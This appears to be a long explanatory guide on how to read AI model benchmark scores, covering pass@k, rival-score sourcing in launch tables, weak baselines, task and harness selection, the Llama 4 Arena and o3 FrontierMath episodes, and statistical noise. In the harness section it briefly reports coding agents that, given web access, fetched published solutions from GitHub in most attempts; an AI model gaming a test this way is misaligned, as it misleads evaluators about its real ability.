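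The study covered models released up to mid-2026, and later ones have improved quickly on the Google benchmark. The benchmark's family score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains don't refute the Princeton result, because the benchmark uses short questions and its score rewards accuracy as well as consistency, but they make it risky to assume that reliability is still not improving.

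### When extra attempts are fair

Pass@k is the right measure when a machine can check each answer and failed attempts do no harm. The clearest case is mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, where a proof checker accepts or rejects every attempt. Someone who needs a theorem proved needs only one attempt in 1,000 to succeed, though the other 999 add to the cost. Similarly, an intruder who can keep trying to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once.

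Code is a less clear case. If a programmer already has good tests, repeated attempts can turn a weak model into a useful one, as Brown and colleagues showed. But benchmarks such as DeepSWE hide their tests from the agent, and a real user may have no such tests. Chen and colleagues gave the example of autocomplete, where there are no tests and the user wants to see one suggestion. For that purpose, the relevant Codex-S score is 37.7% or 44.5%, not 77.5%.

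Best-of-n and consensus scores are fair when the selection is part of the product. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated many programs for each contest problem, filtered and ranked them, and solved 43% of 77 problems. A customer who bought that system would benefit from all the attempts.

A pass@1 score can still involve more than one try. An agent can run its code, see it fail and try again many times within one attempt. A harness can also make eight complete attempts, submit the best and truthfully call the result pass@1. So readers should check how the submitted answer was produced, or at least what it cost.

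Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person reviews its work, yet be unacceptable when it works alone. Someone buying an assistant can therefore look at pass@1, but someone buying an agent to work alone needs pass^k, with k set to roughly the number of times it does the job between inspections.

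### What the footnote should state

A score should be reported with both k, the number of attempts it allows, and n, the number of attempts sampled per problem. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes that most developers of coding models report pass@1 but base it on very different numbers of attempts. The tests run for StarCoder, for example, used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's servers. Both are valid measurements of pass@1, but the one based on 200 attempts has less chance error.

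The footnote should also give the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A pass@1 score calculated from the varied attempts used for voting can therefore be a little lower than the model's best.

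If a rule was used to choose among the attempts, the reader needs to know the rule and whether it had access to the grader's tests. The reader also needs to know how refusals, timeouts and empty answers were scored. Kelly and colleagues report nearly all of this for their benchmark: they made six attempts per question at each provider's default temperature, listed every model's effort setting, allowed no tools, and gave a zero to any attempt that failed or came back empty.

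For a chart like xAI's, a sufficient footnote might read as follows (the details are invented):

> Every model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, at temperature 0.7 and high effort, without tools. Solid bars show pass@1, averaged over all 64 attempts. Pale extensions show cons@64. Ties and blank answers count as wrong.

Anyone who has run 64 attempts for a vote can also calculate the share that were correct, so publishing both scores requires no extra testing. If a launch chart shows only the consensus score, the developer almost certainly has the other one.

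## Check how the rival models were scored

A launch table compares a new model's scores with its rivals' scores. The developer normally tests the new model, but the rivals' scores may come from their own developers' announcements, a public leaderboard, an independent tester, or tests run by the new model's developer. One table can mix all of these sources and still look like the results of a single experiment.

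### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced models in the first week of September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Each published a score on version 1.1 of the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

| Model | Score | What is known about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's own, average of five trials, presumably at its default of maximum effort; no harness named |
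| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | agrees with the 74% on Datacurve's public leaderboard, at high effort in mini-SWE-agent |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own, at maximum effort in mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own, best score at any effort setting; no harness named |

The figure for Fable 5.1 is in Anthropic's system card, and those for Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra are on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Google's figure is in Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, which reproduces part of the launch table. The details of Meta's run and the leaderboard come from Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

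In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warned against reading these four scores as a ranking, with Meta first and Anthropic far behind, because they don't come from one controlled experiment. The top three are within 1.7 points of each other, so a different harness or effort setting could easily reorder them.

Fable 5.1's deficit is larger, but its score may not be its best. Anthropic reviewed the failed attempts and found that the model had sometimes done more than an ambiguous task required, and the hidden tests had then rejected valid code. On FrontierCode, where extra changes also lose points, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. If DeepSWE follows the same pattern, the model can do better than 67.4%, whereas OpenAI's 74.1% is by definition the best score from any of Astra's settings.

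### Trace each number to its source

Readers can trace a rival's score by looking it up in the rival's own launch documents and on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A match to the decimal usually identifies the source. For example, one row of OpenAI's table gives scores for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic's system card includes both the leaderboard's scores and Anthropic's own, so readers can check the rivals' scores in that one document.

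| Model | Score in OpenAI's table | Matching source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | OpenAI's own result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Anthropic's own test, ten trials |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | public leaderboard, three trials |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | public leaderboard, three trials |

Five numbers in OpenAI's table come from three sources. Together they show a gain of 31.2 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while Anthropic, which tested both models itself, found a gain of 27.9. OpenAI's table therefore slightly overstates a competitor's improvement. On DeepSWE, the same table shows Fable 5.1 scoring lower than Fable 5, at 67.4% against 69.9%. The 67.4% is Anthropic's figure, and the 69.9% rounds to the 70% that Datacurve had measured for Fable 5, so the apparent decline could be a difference between testers.

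Marie used the same method on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where OpenAI's scores for three Claude models (65.0, 63.8 and 63.6) match Anthropic's exactly. Marie also reported a match on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but OpenAI's page now shows different figures for two of the models. OpenAI may have edited the row after launch, so it is worth saving a copy of any table you plan to cite.

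Rival scores may also be rounded. Meta's table lists 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, which look like the leaderboard's whole percentages with a zero added. OpenAI lists 73.7% and 72.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Opus 5 by 0.3 points in Google's table but leads it by 0.1 in OpenAI's. One successful attempt out of 452 is worth 0.2 points, so these gaps are too small to rank the two models.

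Methodology notes can save readers this work. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the note for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lists the exceptions to Google's usual practice of quoting rivals' self-reported scores. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Google tested its own model, took the scores for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast from Artificial Analysis, and used OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5 mini. Meta's note for Muse Spark 1.3, as Tenten describes it, is less specific about most rows. Meta used the highest comparable score for each rival, which could come from Meta's own test, a leaderboard or the rival's developer.

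### When tables disagree about the same model

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each task has several checkpoints, and the partial score is the average share of credit earned. Claude Opus 5 received three different partial scores in the September tables.

| Table | Opus 5 | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | 75.4% | August tasks with later corrections, including Anthropic's fixes to setup and grading |
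| OpenAI | 70.2% | official tasks and grading, limited to tasks that work offline |
| Meta | 68.3% | no explanation in the table |

Anthropic reran its older models under the new conditions and warned readers not to compare the results with those from earlier releases of the benchmark. Google then copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement, according to Marie.

Whether GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 5 depends on which Opus 5 score is used. Astra scored 72.6%, above the 70.2% for Opus 5 in OpenAI's table but below the 75.4% that Anthropic reported. OpenAI was right to use 70.2%, because that score and Astra's both come from the offline version of the test. However, OpenAI left the cell for Fable 5.1 blank. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's test, and the same lead on the offline version would give it about 72.7%, level with Astra. That is only an estimate, but it makes OpenAI's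 claim to lead in computer use much less secure than the table suggests.

The disagreement is even larger on AutomationBench, in which an agent carries out business tasks in a simulated company.

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 49.6% |

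Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses private tasks. Meta's figure is almost twice as high. A change in the model could hardly explain that difference, so Meta may have used public tasks or a different scoring method.

Muse Spark's 49.6% and Astra's 41.4% are not on the same scale, but a model that appears in both tables can serve as a common reference. Muse Spark is 0.7 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's, so Astra is probably the better of the two on this kind of work. This method gives only a rough estimate of the gap, because changing the test doesn't affect every model equally. For example, Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table but by 3.6 in Meta's.

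### Unequal care, and the case for quoting published scores

Marie argues that the main problem with these tables is asymmetry. The developer can try many configurations of its own model and report the best result, while a rival may be represented by an older, rounded or lower-effort score. xAI's chart was an extreme case because it had no 64-attempt score for o3-mini-high.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with an extra instruction to avoid unrelated changes and needless test files. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported scores without it. Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, so the instruction could account for the whole lead. OpenAI disclosed the instruction in a footnote and explained that its coding product uses similar wording, which makes Astra's score realistic for customers. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is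 still uneven.

Scores can also mislead when each developer tests every rival itself. When Google DeepMind ran Claude 4.5 Haiku on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the model kept replying that it had no reliable information. A low score in such a case could reflect caution or an unsuitable prompt as much as ignorance. A company also has little incentive to spend weeks getting the best results from a competitor's product. Marie therefore prefers a published score to a poorly configured rerun, provided the table names the source and the test conditions match.

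Rerunning rival models can produce another set of scores. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark in which an AI model grades the answers.

| Model | Graded by OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | Graded by Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% | 59.8% |

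Every Claude model scored 2.4 to 4 points lower in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's. Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points in the first column, but would have led by only 0.1 if OpenAI had quoted Anthropic's score for Fable 5. The first column is the better comparison because one tester graded all four models in the same way.

Official leaderboards have flaws too. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, were about three points higher than the leaderboard's. In 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 leaderboard runs, the harness (the software around the model) recorded no work, and the leaderboard counted those runs as failures. This lowered the score by up to 3.4 points. A developer who quoted that score in good faith would have penalized the model for a fault in the harness.

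Some unequal treatment is harmless. On SWE-bench Verified, Meta averaged the original Muse Spark's score over 15 attempts per problem and Grok 4.2's over only 10. Averaging over fewer attempts doesn't push Grok's score down.

### A table full of losses

Developers don't always arrange the comparison in their own favour. In August 2026, xAI published a table comparing Grok 4.6 with three other models on ten benchmarks. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the best score on five of them, Grok on three and GPT-5.6 Sol on two. On DeepSWE, Grok scored 65.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%.

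xAI's rule for choosing rivals' scores was generous. It took the best figure that the rival's developer or anyone else had published, and it listed the rivals at maximum effort while running Grok at high. Taking the higher of two measurements tends to favour the rival, since any lucky result gets into the table.

Some of xAI's scores for rival models can be checked. Both rivals' scores on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, match Anthropic's later system card. For Fable 5 on FrontierCode, xAI gave 63.6%, while Anthropic gives 64.9% at the effort setting just below maximum. So a rival's maximum setting isn't always its best, though Grok's 61.3% is lower than both figures.

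Commercial interest may explain some of the candour. Grok's main attraction was its price, and Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.84 per task against $1.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company selling a cheaper model has less to lose by showing that its model is slightly behind. OpenAI also printed a row it lost, in which Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Such rows are a good sign, but they need the same checks as rows the developer won.

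### Weak baselines in research papers

In a research paper, the rival is often an older or simpler method, and the researchers usually test it themselves. They know their own method well and may have spent months improving it, but they run the rival on its default settings. This difference in tuning can create a gap in scores by itself. If two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies between configurations with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 50 configurations will beat the average by about 4.5 points. Researchers who report the best of 50 for their own method and a single default run for the other will typically report a gain of about that size, even though neither method is better.

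*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two reviews that found weak baselines to be common. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods. These equations describe things like heat and fluid flow. In 60 of the papers (79%), the researchers had understated how well the conventional methods performed.

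A speed comparison can mislead when the two methods differ in accuracy. A conventional solver divides space into a grid and time into steps. In two dimensions, halving the grid spacing creates four times as many points and often requires twice as many time steps, so the calculation takes about eight times as long. If a machine learning model is exactly as fast and as accurate as a solver on a coarse grid, it will look about 64 times faster than the same solver with a quarter of the spacing, because the spacing has been halved twice (8 × 8). But anyone satisfied with the model's accuracy could run the solver on the coarse grid and get the same speed.

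The other review, by Chandak and colleagues (2025), looked at seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved a language model's reasoning. According to Stoltz and colleagues, the reviewers could not confirm the gains, because the papers' scores for the models before this training were well below scores that others had already reported.

An honest researcher can make this mistake through a small error in the setup. Stoltz and colleagues list several possible causes, including the wording of the prompt, a limit on the length of the text, and software that fails to recognise a correct answer. For example, a model might solve 60% of the problems but write a third of its correct answers in a format that the grading program can't read. Its measured score is 40%. If training teaches it only to use the right format, the score rises to 60%, and the paper reports a 20-point improvement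 in reasoning. (These numbers are invented.)

These reviews show that a paper's own baseline is weak evidence of how much a method helps. They don't show that machine learning fails to speed up such calculations or that reinforcement learning doesn't work. The quickest way to check a baseline is often to search for the model's score in earlier papers. If others got 58% from a model that the new paper puts at 40%, most of the claimed gain is in doubt.

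### Human baselines

Comparisons with people have the same problems, and developers often describe the people only vaguely. Google's launch post for Gemini credited human experts with 89.8% on MMLU, which can't be one person's score because nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

A human score also depends on how the testers combine several people's results. Suppose five experts each solve 40% of a set of problems, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A model that scores 70% does far better than the average expert but far worse than the five combined, so a developer could truthfully describe it as above or below human level. For BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Anthropic separates the problems that human experts solved from those they did not. A model that solves 80% of the first group could still have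 done as well as a typical expert, who might not have solved all of them either.

In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that the model had beaten a "human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity". The baseline measures how many moves a player needs to finish a game level. To interpret the result, a reader has to know whether the baseline represents an average player or one of the best, and whether the people were playing for the first time. For most human baselines, it also matters how many people took part, how long they had, what tools they could use and whether they were paid to do well.

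### Four questions for any baseline

A reader deciding whether to accept a lead over any baseline needs to know whether both sides had the same tasks, cost and tuning, and whether the baseline is the current version. The table applies these questions to Meta's DeepSWE result, in which Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0%.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Same tasks? | Yes. Both models took version 1.1 in mini-SWE-agent. |
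| Same cost? | Unknown. Meta's page lists prices per token but not how many tokens each task took. |
| Same tuning? | Unclear. Both ran at maximum effort, but Meta tested its own model and Datacurve tested Opus 5. |
| Current version? | Not entirely. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a day earlier, and Meta's table doesn't include it. |

Readers can also check whether the winning configuration is available to use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reported that Meta was holding back the maximum setting for more safety tests. Artificial Analysis tested the setting customers could use and gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

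## Check which tests, tasks and agent software were chosen

Even when a developer's comparison table is fair to every rival, the developer has chosen which benchmarks to show, which of their tasks to run, which harness to use and which version of the model to test. Each of these choices can raise a score without improving the product.

### Which benchmarks

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks developers chose to show the public in 2025. They read the launch announcements for 139 models from 11 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but left out model cards and research papers, which the general public rarely sees. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, counting minor variants as one, and found 231.

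The developers' choices of benchmarks overlapped very little. Of the benchmarks listed, 146 (63%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in just one launch. The most common, the AIME 2025 maths exam, appeared in only 46.8% of the launches analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two random launches would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468) and the fifteenth benchmark less than 3% of the time. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements will often find few benchmarks in common.

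The 63% figure makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is, because a test that one company mentioned once counts as much as AIME. Still, *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) found a similar scarcity in developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The scores filled only 10.3% of the table, about 15 per configuration. The paper's comparison table from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, covered 14 benchmarks and was 64% full.

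A blank cell in a results table can mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it left out a result it disliked. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the ten or so that its model wins, the table will show an average lead of about 2.4 points.

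Developers also write some of the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Developers' labels for what a test measures are also unreliable. They presented LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, as a test of coding only 54% of the time, and some called it a test of reasoning.

Readers can quickly compare the list of benchmarks with the one from the developer's previous launch. The developer may have dropped a benchmark for a good reason, such as the flaws OpenAI cited when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. If the developer gives no reason, readers can check whether a rival has taken the lead on that test.

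### Which tasks

A developer can also run only part of a benchmark. The effect on the score is

gain = share of tasks dropped × (score on the remaining tasks − score on the dropped tasks).

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides real numbers for this calculation. It divides SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and 447 others. The table uses each model's first run in Claude Code.

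| Model | 45 hardest tasks | Other tasks | All tasks | Gain from dropping the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.3% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% | 4.2 points |

The hardest tasks make up about 9.2% of the total, so dropping them raises the Qwen model's score by 9.2% × (69.7 − 24.4) = 4.2 points. The weakest model gains the most because it does much worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. If its developer dropped those tasks without saying so and copied rivals' scores from the full benchmark, the model would look 4.2 points closer to every rival than it is.

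When a developer discloses how many of a benchmark's tasks it ran, readers can calculate the lowest and highest scores possible on the full benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had left out the other 23 in its tests of o3 and o4-mini because of problems running them. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, which means it solved about 357 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be 71.4% (357 ÷ 500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.0% (380 ÷ 500) if it solved them all.

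Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, which falls within that range. If Anthropic's score covers all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the missing 23 to stay ahead. It probably would have solved about 17 if those tasks were of average difficulty, so the two models were practically tied.

Sometimes a score shows that only some of a test's tasks were counted. On a single run of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 points, so a score of 74.9% is impossible. A score like this can also come from averaging several runs, but it is a good reason to look for a footnote.

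Benchmark builders also select tasks. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any model not used as a filter. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of questions, and their successes are independent. If the organizers keep only the questions that B failed, A will score 50% and B will score zero, although they are equally good. A launch table that compares a new model with one of the models used as a filter will exaggerate progress in the same way.

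### Which harness

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested the effect of changing only how a harness handles an agent's earlier work. The model could read just 20,480 tokens at a time, a limit that a coding agent quickly reaches. It solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks when the harness passed along the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent stalled or repeated itself. Leading models can read far more text at once, so the effect on them should usually be smaller.

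Access to tools can invalidate a test. Liu and Han allowed web access in some early runs, and the agent fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

Reports of how much the harness matters vary widely. Epoch AI's study of benchmarking found that, of the choices made in setting up a test, the harness affected agents' scores the most. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) also reports a large difference between harnesses, for Claude Opus 4.5. But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found small differences when they ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks.

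| Model and test | Difference between harnesses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 points (45.9% and 55.4%) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
| MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench Pro | up to 8 points | Vats and Golev |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Terminal-Bench Pro | up to 2 points | Vats and Golev |

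*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger experiment that also suggests the harness has a small effect. It tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the task explained 32%.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measured the effect. A figure such as "up to 15 points" describes the most extreme case. Most comparisons rest on one run per harness, so some of the gap is due to chance. A harness can also do badly because nobody connected it properly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

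Liu and Han ran seven models in three agent harnesses and repeated many runs with nothing changed. Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model, but the choice made a substantial difference for some. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

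Developers can exploit this by trying several harnesses and publishing only the best result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 10 and 15 of the 45 hardest tasks in six runs across the three harnesses. Its average score was 26% and its best was 33%, so publishing only the best run would add seven points, partly from the harness and partly from luck.

The harness often affects cost more than the score. In Vats and Golev's tests, the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Liu and Han found much smaller differences in cost. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

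Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A table that compares the new model in its own product with rivals in a basic harness serves neither purpose.

### Llama 4 and the Arena

Sometimes the model on the chart isn't the one people can use. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings like chess ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model entered the rankings in second place.

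Meta's announcement attributed the rating of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". Willison first reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* without noticing those words, then added a correction. LMArena said, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the model that Meta had actually released, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

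Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle also denied that the company had trained the models on test questions, according to Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, but that was a different accusation. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave the most damaging account. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account is consistent with the Arena ranking.

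*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the launch, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The Arena let developers publish only the variant they preferred, so they could choose the one with the highest rating.

How much this helps depends on how much the variants' ratings vary. If their standard deviation is s, the best of 10 will typically beat the average by 1.5s, the best of 27 by 2.0s and the best of 50 by a little over 2.2s. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results are inconsistent, because more variants should produce a larger gain.

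In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a spread of only 5 points. On the Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, while a 100-point lead means winning 64%. LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

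Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their ratings was noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can submit a model twice and keep the higher rating benefits from noise.

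New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a real difference between variants. LMArena considers that part legitimate because the developer has found a better model. This is a fair defence if the developer releases that model, but Meta released a different one.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the new model's rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would bar developers from ever withdrawing a score.

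### o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. When the public version of o3 came out four months later, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Several things had changed between the two tests. The released o3 was a different model from the December preview, as ARC Prize also found. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results could differ. OpenAI had used a lot of inference compute for its highest score, and may have used a better harness. Epoch AI had also expanded the problem set from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI's December chart did include a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured, but the 25% score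 got the attention.

OpenAI also had the advantage of having funded FrontierMath. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI agreed with Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until the o3 announcement. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for a trustworthy evaluation. The deal gave outsiders less reason to trust the announced score, but the later drop to 10% is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the differences in model, compute and problems could explain it.

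### How far to trust self-reported scores

These cases might suggest that developers routinely inflate their scores. Epoch AI checked this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.)

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
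|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. For Llama 4 Maverick, the result was 2.8 ÷ 2.8 = 1. Statisticians normally treat a difference as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors, and none of the eight was that large. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

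The result is reassuring, but the test could have missed modest inflation. The standard error was 2.7 points, so a developer could add five points to its score and still pass. Six of the seven developers that published their own scores reported a higher number than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could be due to chance or slightly better settings. The sample also included only one model per developer, so it left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score was ten points higher than Epoch AI's.

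GPQA Diamond is also an easy case because it is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so a developer has few settings to choose. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader collection of about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. It found 181 groups of results where several organizations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. The paper does not adjust for chance or report whether developers' scores were usually the higher ones, so the figure shows that testers often disagree but not that developers exaggerate.

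Most scores cannot be compared with a second report, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in the collection. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Developers also have the most freedom to choose tasks, tools and harness on agent benchmarks, so independent tests are most useful there.

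## Check whether the gap is larger than the noise

Even when two models take the same test in the same harness, one can score higher by chance. A second run, or a different set of tasks of the same kind, would give slightly different scores. Before trying to explain a gap, readers should check whether chance could have produced it.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a randomly chosen task, and each task scores 1 if solved and 0 if not. The average score is p. A solved task lies 1 − p above the average, and a failed one lies p below it. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is therefore

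p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For a score of 75% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 113) = 0.041, or 4.1 points. Chance moves a score by less than 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is 75% plus or minus 8 points. A gap of 1.7 points, or about two tasks, separated the top three models in September's launches.

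| Number of tasks | Standard error at 75% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
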